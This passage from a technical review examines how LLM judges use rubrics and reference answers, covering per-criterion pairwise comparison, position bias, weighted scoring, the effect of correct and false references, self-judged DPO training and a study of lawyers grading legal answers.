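In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) measured how much separate marking hurts a judge's performance on BigCodeReward, a benchmark in which people compared two programs written for the same request. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, reads the code and sees any output or screenshots. People called 11.6% of the 3,785 test pairs ties.

| How the judge uses criteria | Agreement |
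|---|---|
| No criteria | 60.4% |
| Separate marks, equal weights | 47.5% |
| Separate marks, weights chosen by a model | 49.6% |
| Separate marks, then a final pairwise verdict | 50.3% |
| Separate marks on criteria from recursive rubric decomposition | 51.2% to 55.0% |
| The same kind of criteria, with both answers compared on each | 61.8% |
| Full CriterAlign method | 66.3% |

Every version that marked the two answers separately did worse than the judge with no criteria. Ties and crude addition of the marks can't fully explain this, because replacing the addition with a final pairwise verdict barely helped. If the final judge could read both answers, as it does in the full method, the separate marks must have made its verdicts worse. The judge may have marked the two answers by different standards.

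Comparing the answers on each criterion recovered the loss. Li, Cvejić and colleagues found that this was 6.8 points better than the best version with separate marks, which also used a weighted sum. It was 8.5 to 10.6 points better than the versions of recursive decomposition that ended in a pairwise verdict, but only 1.4 points better than using no criteria.

### What each step of CriterAlign adds

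The full method begins with 16 to 20 criteria that the judge model writes after seeing the request and both answers. For each criterion, the judge chooses A, B, a tie or "insufficient evidence". A final call reads the answers again, along with these smaller verdicts, and names the winner. Three additions raised agreement further:

- **Splitting tied criteria.** A tie may mean that the criterion is too broad, so a model divides it into as many as two narrower ones and the judge tries again. This added 0.4 points.
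- **Removing verdicts that depend on order.** The judge repeats each comparison with the answers swapped, and the method drops any criterion on which the verdict doesn't hold. This added 1.0 point.
- **Guidance from past disagreements.** A model reads examples of the judge's verdicts and the human votes, then describes what people cared about that the judge neglected or overrated. General guidance added 1.4 points, and guidance for each of six types of task added 1.7.

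These figures depend on the order in which the team added the steps. The smallest could also be due to chance, since the margin of error is about 1 point if a step changes whether the judge is right on a tenth of the pairs.

The test for order dependence showed a strong bias towards the first answer. Before the filter, the judge favoured the first answer on 44.4% of criteria and the second on 31.5%. After the filter, the shares were 40.3% and 42.0%. The filter would tend to even out the shares whether or not the remaining verdicts were right, so the gain of 1 point is the better measure of its value.

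The guidance contributed most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it from a separate fifth of the dataset, using the human votes and another model's guesses at the reasons behind them. Its main point is that people care more about whether a program works and looks right than about whether its code is tidy or efficient. Some of the advice is careless, such as measuring a diagram's accuracy partly by checking for smooth animations.

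Even so, adding the guidance to the judge's ordinary prompt, with no list of criteria, raised agreement from 60.4% to 64.4%, about two-thirds of the full method's gain, without the extra calls. Within the full method, guidance helped more when the judge was applying criteria to compare answers than when it was writing them. Agreement was 62.2% without guidance, 63.4% with guidance only for writing criteria, and 64.6% with guidance only for applying them.

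The method also worked when the judge, rather than a stronger model, wrote the guidance. When Google's Gemma 4 31B wrote its own guidance from the human votes, the full method raised its agreement from 57.7% to 64.5%, slightly more than with Sonnet's guidance. The useful information therefore seems to have come from the votes.

Li, Cvejić and colleagues also tried the method on the web applications from *WebDevJudge*, using guidance from the original dataset. Agreement was 65.0% for the plain judge, 67.7% with guidance alone, 68.0% with criterion-by-criterion comparison alone and 68.7% with both. For these applications, letting the judge weigh the criteria in a final verdict may work better than the fixed formula used with the rubric tree. But the sample is small, so a gain of 3 points is only just outside the likely margin of error.

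*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) offers some further support for having the judge give a final verdict. It tested DeepSeek V3 as a judge for a company's in-house model and measured agreement with people by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On content generation, kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.79 when the judge marked both answers on every criterion and then gave an overall verdict. On summaries, it rose from 0.61 to 0.68 when the judge only read the checklist before choosing. These are the best results from several methods on each task, so they probably overstate what any one method would achieve.

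### A correct verdict for incomplete reasons

One published example shows that the smaller verdicts need checking too. A user wanted a C++ program for Rule 30, which turns each cell in a row on or off based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The plain judge chose answer A because its code was simpler and its output had no colours. CriterAlign chose answer B, citing B's colours, readability and handling of the edges.

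B is the better answer because it implements the rule correctly, while A's code gets three of the rule's eight cases wrong. Starting from a single live cell, A's program prints one diagonal line instead of the expected triangular pattern. The published criteria don't identify this difference. One of them also gives B credit for letting the user change the number of generations while the program runs, which neither program does. Li, Cvejić and colleagues acknowledge this last mistake. A long list of criteria can thus lead to the right choice while missing the most important difference.

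### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once

CriterAlign compares both answers on all the criteria in a single call. Other systems make a separate call for each criterion, partly to reduce the halo effect. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether separate calls make the marks more accurate. In September 2026, they ran three inexpensive judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on nine sets of human-marked texts, including chemistry answers, medical advice, essays and dialogue. Each judge marked every text one criterion at a time, then again with the whole rubric in the prompt.

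In 16 of the 27 comparisons, the two methods were at parity, meaning that the 90% interval for the difference lay within 5 points of zero. Seven were inconclusive, and only four showed a significant difference. Reading the whole rubric raised accuracy on learners' essays by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini, but it lowered Luna's accuracy on answers to everyday questions by 5.3 points and Gemini's on chatbot replies by 4.5.

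Across all nine sets, Luna gained 1.5 points with the whole rubric, Gemini 1.4 and DeepSeek 0.3. Without the essays, Luna and Gemini each lost less than a point with it, and neither loss was significant. The whole rubric also cost 45% less for Luna, 44% less for Gemini and 19% less for DeepSeek.

Switching between the two methods changed 12% to 24% of the marks, depending on the judge, while repeating the whole-rubric calls on a sample changed 7% to 14%. The extra changes did not make the marks consistently better or worse.

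The evidence is mixed. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes earlier work on essay scoring and instruction following in which separate calls tended to help and more complex rubrics hurt. Rao and Callison-Burch tested judges that mark single texts, so their result doesn't show whether separate calls would help a judge that compares two answers. It does suggest that CriterAlign's large recovery came from showing the judge both answers, and that splitting up the rubric would not have been enough.

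### The order of grades and criteria

A rubric can introduce its own position bias. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) noted in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that choosing a grade from a list resembles answering a multiple-choice question. They gave six judges the same five grade descriptions in ten different orders, with each grade appearing twice in each position. A judge unaffected by position would choose each position 20% of the time.

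On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Telling the judges to ignore the order had almost no effect, but showing them worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

When a judge scored several criteria in one call, a criterion's position in the list also affected its average score in 58 of 60 tests. The largest shift was 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

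Xu and colleagues then ranked four answers to each request, once with scores averaged over the ten orders and once with scores from the usual order. The top answer differed on 15% to 41% of requests. Position bias probably explains only some of this, because GPT-OSS-120B had very little of it and its top answer still changed on 21% to 38% of requests. Averaging over ten orders also produces fractional scores, which can separate answers that tie in whole-number scores.

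Averaging over different orders also brought scores closer to human ratings for the more biased judges. Averaging over three orders gave 70% of the benefit of averaging over ten, while repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%. All these tests scored one answer at a time. A pairwise judge that doesn't pick from a list of grades avoids the first kind of bias, but the order of its criteria could still affect the verdict.

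### Weights written for the pair

A weighted sum can work better if the judge compares the answers first. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, have a model describe how two answers differ and then write weighted criteria for that pair. On each criterion $k$, the judge gives a comparative score $v_k$ from −2 to +2. A program outside the judge combines the scores using the weights $w_k$:

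$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The Rule 30 example shows how the weights and the wider scale can change the winner. Suppose "computes the correct rule" has a weight of 6 and a score of +2, in favour of B. "Has simple code" and "uses plain text" each have a weight of 1 and a score of −1, in favour of A. A wins two of the three criteria, but B wins overall because the weighted score is (12 − 1 − 1)/8 = 1.25.

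Minor criteria may also deserve less weight because judges seem to mark them less reliably. In *Autorubric* (2026), two judges marked research reports against criteria weighted from 1 to 3. Agreement between them (kappa) was 0.48 on the least important criteria and 0.53 to 0.57 on the others.

Jia and colleagues tested several versions of their system with the same judge, Qwen 3 235B. The table gives their accuracy figures in percent.

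| Version | RewardBench 2 | PPE, Chinese | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 86.1 | 76.2 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| Pairwise, without describing differences first | 88.9 | 80.6 | 91.8 | 88.5 |
| Full system | 90.7 | 82.3 | 93.0 | 91.6 |

The full system beat separate scoring by 6.1 points on PPE, where the labels are users' preferences, but by only 0.7 on JudgeBench, where only one answer is correct. This makes sense because a judge can check whether an answer is correct without seeing another one. When the model wrote criteria from the request alone, accuracy was 86.2% on RewardBench 2 and 75.5% on PPE, about the same as with separate scoring. Much of the advantage therefore depended on choosing criteria that suited each pair.

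These figures don't show how much the rubric itself helped, because Jia and colleagues did not test the same judge without criteria. They are also hard to compare with results from other studies. The system judges each pair in both orders and answers "Same" if the verdicts conflict, which happened on 20.1% of the PPE pairs. That share and the 82.3% accuracy add up to more than 100%, so not every "Same" can have been counted as an error. If the 82.3% excludes those pairs, the system picked the right winner on about 66% of all pairs. Jia and colleagues also flagged apparent errors in the PPE labels with the help of strong LLM judges, which could favour systems that judge in a similar way.

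### Faults of the pipeline and faults of the rubric

The sharp losses on code preferences came mainly from the pipeline, since similar criteria did no harm when the judge compared the answers directly. Unnecessary ties, equal weights and sensitivity to the order of grades are also pipeline faults, and designers can reduce them without changing the rubric's criteria.

A better pipeline cannot make up for a rubric with the wrong criteria. GPT-OSS-120B's own criteria lowered its agreement on ordinary chat pairs even in side-by-side comparison. A sound pipeline may also add little, and in CriterAlign comparison alone added 1.4 points. Human votes added more, both in CriterAlign and in the system from Jia and colleagues, who had refined the general principles behind their criteria by testing them on about 2,000 labelled pairs. With the unrefined principles, accuracy fell by 5.3 points on RewardBench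 2 and 7.7 on PPE, even though the judge still compared both answers on every criterion.

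## Experiments with reference answers

A reference answer can help a judge by supplying a fact the judge lacks or by showing what kind of response the user wanted.

Knowing the facts matters most when answers are either right or wrong. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) asked financial professionals to write difficult questions with full solutions. One question is how a telephone lease affects Abigail's 2023 accounts. The lease runs for two years from April 2023, and she pays $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year. Under the accounting standard, she can spread the cost of low-value items evenly, so the expense for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875, regardless of what she has paid. A judge that doesn't know this rule might accept an answer that reports the $3,000 payment, but with a reference answer it only has to compare the two figures.

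A reference's example of the wanted style matters more when the judge already knows the facts. One request in the *HREF* benchmark (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is to rewrite "My vegetable garden was eaten by a donkey" in the active voice. Any capable judge can do this, but if the reference is only one short sentence, the judge has a reason to mark down an answer that adds a grammar lesson. Neither facts nor an example of style helps much with another request in the benchmark, for a poem about tacos, because there is no fact to check and an excellent poem may look nothing like the reference.

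### A test on ten mathematics questions

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, each with answers from two weak models. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, for a total of 20 judgments, and failed if it called a wrong answer correct. It failed 14 times with the ordinary prompt and 6 times when prompted to solve the problem before grading. It failed 3 times when it solved the problem in a separate call and then received its own solution as a reference.

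GPT-4 could work out everything in this reference for itself. The separate call helped because when GPT-4 solved a problem with the two answers in view, it often repeated their exact mistakes. With only ten questions, the difference between 3 and 6 failures could be luck, but the drop from 14 to 3 is unlikely to be.

The method works only if the judge's solution is right. Krumdick and colleagues later checked the GPT-4 references that MT-Bench supplies for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

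### References from a stronger model

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, ran a much larger test. They gave references written by GPT-4o to 11 weaker judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The judges compared 1,385 human-labelled pairs from five sources: the natural and adversarial parts of LLMBar, MT-Bench, InstruSum (summaries written to detailed instructions), and part of HREF. Every pair had a winner, and each judge saw it in both orders. The table gives average agreement in percent.

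| Prompt | LLMBar natural | LLMBar adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | HREF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 83.1 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 70.2 | 72.0 | 72.3 |
| Basic, reference inserted | 85.5 | 66.3 | 74.5 | 70.7 | 72.8 | 74.0 |
| New prompt, no reference | 83.4 | 67.8 | 70.9 | 71.0 | 75.4 | 73.7 |
| New prompt, with reference and instructions for using it | 86.8 | 74.9 | 76.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 79.1 |

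Reference answers probably add about 5 points in Shi and colleagues' tests. They report a larger gain of 6.8 points, from 72.3% to 79.1%, but part of that comes from their new prompt, which asks the judge to check facts and to prefer brief answers. Adding a reference to that same prompt raises the score by 5.4 points, and their separate figures for each judge imply an average gain of 4.2.

Just inserting the reference into the basic prompt added 1.7 points. The new prompt includes instructions to check the facts in each answer against the reference, consider how closely each answer matches it, and discourage material that goes beyond it. These instructions probably account for much of the difference. They also turn the reference into something like a rubric, since a judge could apply the criterion "don't add more than the reference contains" to any request.

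The basic prompt and the full method differ by 13.2 points on the adversarial pairs but only 2.1 on MT-Bench. This makes sense because the wrong answer in an adversarial pair often responds to a different request, so it won't look much like a reference answer to the actual request. In MT-Bench, both answers usually attempt the right task, so resembling GPT-4o's reference answer is weaker evidence of quality.

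The contrast is less sharp if we separate the prompt's effect from the reference's. On the adversarial pairs, the new prompt alone added 6.1 points and the reference another 7.1. On MT-Bench, the new prompt alone lowered agreement by 3.7 points, perhaps because it favored brevity more than the human graders did. Adding the reference then raised agreement by 5.8 points, though some of that gain may only have offset the loss from the prompt.

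A stricter test compares the full method with the best of the five reference-free prompts on each dataset. The gain is then 3.4 points on the adversarial pairs, 0.2 on MT-Bench and 5.4 on HREF, averaging 3.0 across all five datasets. This comparison somewhat understates the benefit of a reference, because nobody could have known in advance which prompt would do best. Still, it suggests that a well-chosen prompt can do about as well as a reference on MT-Bench.

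References helped pairwise comparison at least as much as pointwise scoring. When the judges scored one answer at a time, adding the reference and the instructions raised agreement from 67.8% to 73.6%, a gain of 5.8 points. The equivalent gain in pairwise comparison, from the basic prompt to the full method, was 6.8 points. If references mainly gave the judge a fixed point on the scale, they should have helped pointwise scoring much more, as the rubric tree did with web applications. So references must also help the judge tell which answer is better.

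### Weak judges, strong judges and the quality of the reference

Weaker judges generally gained the most. With the new prompt, the reference added 9.5 points for Mistral Nemo, 8.4 for Mistral 7B and 7.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. It added only 1.2 points for Qwen 2.5 72B and 0.3 for Llama 3.1 70B, and Qwen 2.5 14B lost 0.9. On MT-Bench, the two largest judges averaged 82.4% with the basic prompt and 79.5% with the full method. The drop could be chance, as there are only 200 pairs, but these judges clearly gained little from GPT-4o's help there.

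References that the judges wrote for themselves raised average agreement across the 11 judges only from 72.3% to 73.3%. Replacing them with references from GPT-4o, a better author, raised it by only another 0.7 points, to 74.0%, in the same prompt, which had no instructions for using the reference. GPT-4o itself scored 86.9% with the basic prompt and 87.6% with its own references and the full instructions.

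Shi and colleagues also tested two of the judges with references from weaker models. These figures are averages over four of the datasets, excluding HREF.

| Author of the reference | Llama 3.1 70B as judge | Qwen 2.5 7B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 83.2 | 71.0 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 83.4 | 73.1 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 85.0 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o | 85.6 | 73.5 |

For the large judge, almost all the benefit disappeared when the reference came from Tulu, a much weaker model. The small judge still gained 2.1 points from Tulu's references, though a model of similar size can't have supplied many facts that the judge lacked. A plain attempt at the task may be enough to help the small judge, because it can compare the two answers with it. Differences of a point or two are close to the margin of error here, so this pattern needs more evidence.

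Human corrections to reference answers can help strong judges a little. Shi and colleagues took 23 adversarial pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged while using its own references. An expert rewrote those 23 references without seeing the answers or the labels. GPT-4o's agreement on the full set of 319 pairs rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, or about 5 more pairs. GPT-4.1 rose from 86.7% to 88.6%, and the two largest open judges gained about as much.

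The choice of pairs favours GPT-4o, because it had misjudged all 23 and any change to its verdicts could only help. The results for the other three judges are better evidence, since their mistakes didn't determine which references the expert rewrote, though they may well have misjudged some of the same pairs. The experiment doesn't show what a full set of human-written references would achieve.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

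References help far more when the judge would otherwise have to guess. Krumdick and colleagues combined the 160 questions from the financial professionals with MT-Bench's 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, whose references they corrected. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked each answer correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

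Each judge had answered the questions itself, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. The table averages their results over the five judges.

| The judge's own answer to the question was | No reference | Judge's own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
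| Incorrect | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.74 |

If a judge never declared a tie, a kappa of 0.19 would mean choosing the correct answer about 60% of the time, and 0.74 would mean about 87%. A reference that supplies a missing fact can thus raise accuracy by more than 25 percentage points, several times the average gain that Shi and colleagues found on ordinary requests.

The table also shows why self-written references worked in the 2023 mathematics test. GPT-4 could solve many of those problems, and judges benefit from writing a correct solution before they see other answers. But when a judge gets a question wrong, its own reference repeats the mistake. On questions GPT-4o got wrong, its kappa fell from 0.30 with no reference to 0.16 with its own.

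A small model with a correct reference judged better than a larger model without one. On the questions they couldn't answer, Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.63 with an expert's reference, while GPT-4o reached 0.30 without one. Many models are good at comparing an answer with a correct solution. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), 54 models scored 1,994 answers against correct ones, and 27 of them agreed with human graders at least about as closely as the graders agreed with one another. In the experiments by Jayarao and colleagues, references also helped most on reasoning tasks and hard chat pairs.

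The result from Krumdick and colleagues probably slightly overstates how much the expert references help, because the human markers saw the same references when marking the answers. If a reference contained a questionable judgment, the markers and the judge could both have followed it. The questions were meant to have unambiguous answers, though, and the team dropped the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

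Whether a reference was correct mattered more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, average kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers and 0.69 with the experts' answers. When the team edited the experts' answers to make them wrong while keeping their style, kappa fell to 0.21, far below judging with no reference. Anyone who can't afford to have experts write references can therefore get most of the benefit by having them check a model's answers, but using unchecked references is risky on hard questions.

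### References that contradict the judge

A judge that always followed the wrong references in that last test would have marked nearly every answer incorrect. The judges didn't, mostly because they made errors, such as claiming that an answer matched the reference when it didn't. Sometimes, though, a judge noticed that the reference was wrong and overruled it. This is useful when the judge is right, but it also means that a judge may reject a correct reference that is unfamiliar.

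Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested how often judges reject references they disagree with. They took short factual questions from four datasets and replaced each correct reference with a false one. For a question whose answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, a plausible replacement was another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, and an unrelated one was Joyce John II, who was not a footballer. The team kept only replacements that conflicted with what the judge believed.

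They also wrote one answer to match each reference. The judge saw one answer with one of the two references and had to mark whether the answer matched the reference. The task requires almost no knowledge. If the reference is Lehmann, the judge should mark an answer naming Lehmann correct and one naming Buffon incorrect.

With the original references, GPT-4o was right at least 97% of the time on three of the four datasets. With unrelated replacements, its accuracy fell by an average of 36.5 points across all four. On science questions it dropped from 98.5% to 49.8%, which is no better than chance. Plausible replacements lowered its accuracy by 13.6 points on average. Judges typically erred by rejecting an answer that matched the replacement reference, evidently because they thought the answer was false.

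Several other results point to the judge's own beliefs as the cause:

- When the replacement was what the judge itself believed, the drop almost vanished.
- The drop was larger when the replacement was a famous person than an obscure one.
- It was larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly.

The last of these is fairly reassuring because, in ordinary use, a correct reference is most likely to contradict a judge when a fact has changed since the judge was trained.

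Lee and colleagues then changed the prompt to try to make GPT-4o follow the reference. The table shows how many points GPT-4o's accuracy fell, on average across the four datasets, when they replaced the reference.

| Prompt | Unrelated replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| Stronger instructions | 24.2 | 12.3 |
| Worked examples | 34.2 | 16.0 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 39.3 | 7.6 |
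| Reasoning, majority of several runs | 41.1 | 5.7 |

No prompt solved the problem. Reasoning roughly halved the drop for plausible replacements but slightly increased it for absurd ones, perhaps because it let GPT-4o generate more arguments that the reference couldn't be right.

Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable judges have the same weakness, and among the older models, larger ones did no better. But GPT-5, the strongest of their 13 judges, lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. With unrelated replacements, a version of Qwen 3 30B trained to reason lost 6.7 points on average, while the version without that training lost 29.9. Newer reasoning models seem largely able to distinguish whether an answer is true from whether it matches the reference, which GPT-4o could not do even when the prompt asked it to reason.

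GPT-4o may have resisted the references here because each was a bare name that contradicted a well-known fact, with no reasoning to support it. The experts' references, which helped it so much on questions it had got wrong, set out each step of a difficult calculation, and the judge probably had no strong leaning toward a different answer. Lee and colleagues tested only single answers, so we don't know how often a pairwise judge would pick the familiar answer over the one that matches the reference.

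### Good answers that differ from the reference

A reference shows one good answer, but many requests have several. If the judge treats resemblance to the reference as quality, it will penalise good answers that take another approach.

Suppose that a judge without a reference is right on a share $a$ of pairs. With a reference, it picks the more similar answer on a share $\lambda$ of pairs and decides the rest as before. If the more similar answer is the better one with probability $s$, and the pairs it decides this way are typical, its agreement changes by

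$$(1-\lambda)a + \lambda s - a = \lambda(s - a).$$

The reference helps only if resemblance to it is a better guide than the judge's own opinion, which would explain why weak judges gain more. Shi and colleagues tried asking judges only which answer was closer to GPT-4o's reference. Compared with their prompt without a reference, this raised the scores of the 11 weaker judges from 73.7% to 77.7% but lowered GPT-4o's from 86.8% to 84.6%.

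The value of resembling a reference should also depend on the task. Lyu and colleagues covered 11 kinds of task, collecting human-written references for 438 requests and four human verdicts on each of 1,752 pairs. The people giving the verdicts never saw the references. Judges could declare ties, and one person's verdict matched the majority of the other three 67.0% of the time, so judges had limited room to improve.

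The references raised GPT-4's score from 59.4% to 62.6%, GPT-4 Turbo's from 64.8% to 66.4% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 66.2% to 67.9%. The score of the smallest judge, another Llama 3.1 model, fell from 58.7% to 56.8%. Lyu and colleagues think it wasn't capable enough to use a reference, although small judges in the later study by Shi and colleagues improved a lot when given references with more explicit instructions.

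Changes on individual tasks were larger than these modest averages and went in both directions. Llama 3.1 70B gained 8.2 points on questions about a supplied text, 7.0 on reasoning about numbers and 5.9 on extracting information. It lost 2.8 on brainstorming and 3.2 on open questions, where good answers can differ widely. With only about 160 pairs per task, each figure is uncertain by several points, but GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo also gained on questions about a supplied text and barely changed on brainstorming.

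The share of words that each answer has in common with the reference gives a crude estimate of $s$. For questions about a supplied text, the answer with more overlap won 70.3% of the time, while Llama 3.1 70B without a reference was right 64.8% of the time. For brainstorming, the figures were 52.4% for overlap and 65.3% for Llama. The formula therefore predicts that a reference will help Llama with questions about a text and hurt it on brainstorming, and both happened. The formula's predictions were worse on other tasks. Overlap was slightly more accurate than Llama at fact checking, but the reference lowered Llama's accuracy there by 5 points, and the reference helped Llama on several tasks where overlap was less accurate. A judge presumably uses much more than shared words to assess similarity.

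Human references also differ in style from the answers that models write. All four judges did better with human references than with GPT-4 Turbo's. Yet when Lyu and colleagues asked the same judges to compare the human references with models' answers, the judges strongly preferred the models' answers. A human reference may therefore partly offset a judge's preference for the way models write. Human references also reduced Llama 3.1 70B's slight preference for longer answers.

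Another way to handle valid differences is to write the reference after seeing the answers. In *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 picked one of the two answers at random and improved it, using the other for guidance. GPT-4 then compared both original answers with the improved version.

| GPT-4 as judge | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 81.2 | 70.9 | 72.6 |
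| Reference written from the request alone | 81.5 | 67.7 | 79.9 |
| Reference adapted from an answer | 83.0 | 72.9 | 79.0 |

On AlpacaFarm, which consists of general user requests, an ordinary reference lowered agreement by 3.2 points, while an adapted one raised it by 2.0. On LLMBar, where the judge must identify which answer followed the instruction, both kinds helped, the ordinary reference slightly more. An adapted reference starts from one of the competing answers, so it may keep that answer's faults or make that answer look better than it is. Choosing at random which answer to adapt avoids favouring either position on average, but it can't prevent errors on particular pairs.

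The same team found that a fixed reference can also hurt pointwise scoring. Human references raised the rank correlation between GPT-4's scores and people's scores from 0.35 to 0.41 for translations, but lowered it from 0.24 to 0.18 for stories.

Shi and colleagues tested two ways of using several references. When judges made five separate comparisons, each with a reference from a different strong model, and took a majority vote, average agreement on four datasets rose from 78.2% to 78.9%. When the prompt contained three references at once, agreement was 76.2% if the judge considered an answer's overall similarity to all three and 74.8% if it looked for the closest match. This may be because a bad answer is more likely to resemble one of three references than a single one.

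A shared reference also makes different judges agree more often. In the main experiment by Shi and colleagues, average agreement between pairs of judges rose from 76.6% to 81.4%. Some of this increase came from the judges being right more often. But judges that share a reference also share its mistakes, so a panel of them offers less protection against error than its agreement suggests.

### Training with reference-guided judges

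Shi and colleagues also tested whether better verdicts lead to better models. They trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 60,000 requests. DeepSeek V3, a much stronger model, wrote a reference answer for each request, for about $40 in total.

1. The small model learned to imitate the references.
2. It wrote five new answers to each request.
3. It acted as its own judge and compared all ten possible pairs of these answers, with the reference in the prompt.
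4. The best and worst answers formed a training pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

The table gives scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a strong LLM judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. Every row after the first adds DPO to the imitation stage.

| Source of the verdicts | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
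|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| The model itself, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| The model itself, with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| ArmoRM, a trained reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Most of the improvement came from self-judging, which raised scores by 12 to 16 points without a reference. Adding a reference raised them by another 2.3 to 5.6 points, though the smallest of these gains is within the margin of error. With references, the two models' own verdicts were about as useful as those of ArmoRM, which had to be trained on preference data.

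Word overlap with the reference was a poor reward on its own. When Shi and colleagues used it to choose the training pairs, Llama scored 56.4 on AlpacaEval, only 2.5 points above imitation. Even a small judge evidently contributes something beyond word overlap.

Weaker references, written by GPT-4o-mini, gave uneven results. Using them for judging added 1.8 points to Llama's AlpacaEval score and 16.6 to its Arena-Hard score. The final AlpacaEval score was 44.4, far below the 73.1 with DeepSeek's references, but the Arena-Hard scores were almost the same with either set. It is therefore unclear how much reference quality matters in training.

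Both benchmarks rely on LLM judges, so the gains may partly reflect a style that such judges favour. The training pushes a model towards DeepSeek's style twice, once through imitation and again through the verdicts. Results by task type suggest that style doesn't explain all of the gains, since references substantially improved both models in coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, they helped Llama considerably but Qwen less.

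## What studies of human graders show

Human graders show part of the pattern seen in LLM judges. People who compare two pieces of work without a rubric usually rank them at least as well as people who score each piece with a rubric. But few studies have given people a rubric while they compare, the closest human equivalent of adding a rubric to a pairwise prompt.

### Lawyers scoring and comparing legal work

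In *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers from Stanford University, the data company Snorkel AI and the legal AI company Harvey asked 51 practising lawyers to judge answers to 30 legal tasks, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favour. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three levels of quality, labelled excellent, good and intermediate. For each task, a lawyer either scored one answer from each level using a rubric legal experts had written for that task, or compared the three possible pairs without a rubric or the option of a tie. Each lawyer alternated between the two methods from task to task. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

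| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 | 0.758 (0.494 to 1.021) |
| Pairs in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% | 12.7 points (6.7 to 18.6) |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes | |

The rank correlations make the gap look larger than it is for any one lawyer, because they pool about 17 judgments for each pair of levels in a task. Individual lawyers were right 66.9% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority of 17 would be right 93% of the time, which is close to the 91% of pairs that the pooled comparisons put in the intended order.

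Pooling did little to improve the rubric scores because most criteria in these rubrics, as in many others written by models, didn't distinguish between the levels. Answers from two different levels earned the same points on a criterion about three-quarters of the time. Between excellent and intermediate answers, the excellent answer earned more points on 14.1% of criterion comparisons and fewer on 10.5%, a net advantage of only 3.6 percentage points.

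The lawyers who had a rubric also saw only one answer at a time, so the experiment can't show whether a rubric would have helped or hurt the lawyers who compared answers.

### Doubts about the intended order

*SoK*, the review of legal grading, objects that the quality levels came from a prompt that raised or lowered six qualities together, including depth, precision and completeness. If one answer is better in every respect, a grader can identify it from an overall impression. Rubrics should be most useful for real answers, which often treat one issue well and miss another. The review also notes that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers.

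*JudgmentBench* partly tested the first objection by generating answers that were strong in some qualities and weak in others. GPT-5.4 still put more pairs in the intended order by comparing them (58%) than by scoring them with the rubric (45%), but no lawyers judged these mixed answers. But in a study of real student answers from four US law-school finals, which *SoK* describes, GPT-5 tracked the professor's grades closely when it scored answers with the professor's rubric, and comparing answers with the same rubric added nothing.

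Length is a more serious problem, because the answer from the higher level was also the longer one in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons. The team therefore had Claude rewrite the weaker answer in some pairs to make it longer than the excellent one, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 such pairs. They chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the rewriting.

A simple model separates the effect of length, $L$, from everything else that favours the excellent answer, $Q$:

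$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L.$$

This gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$, so lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57% of the time if both answers were equally long. That is not far above the 54.2% from rubric scores, although the comparison is rough because nobody scored the rewritten answers with the rubrics. The model also assumes that the rewriting changed only the length. A longer legal answer may be more thorough, in which case the lawyers were right to change their minds.

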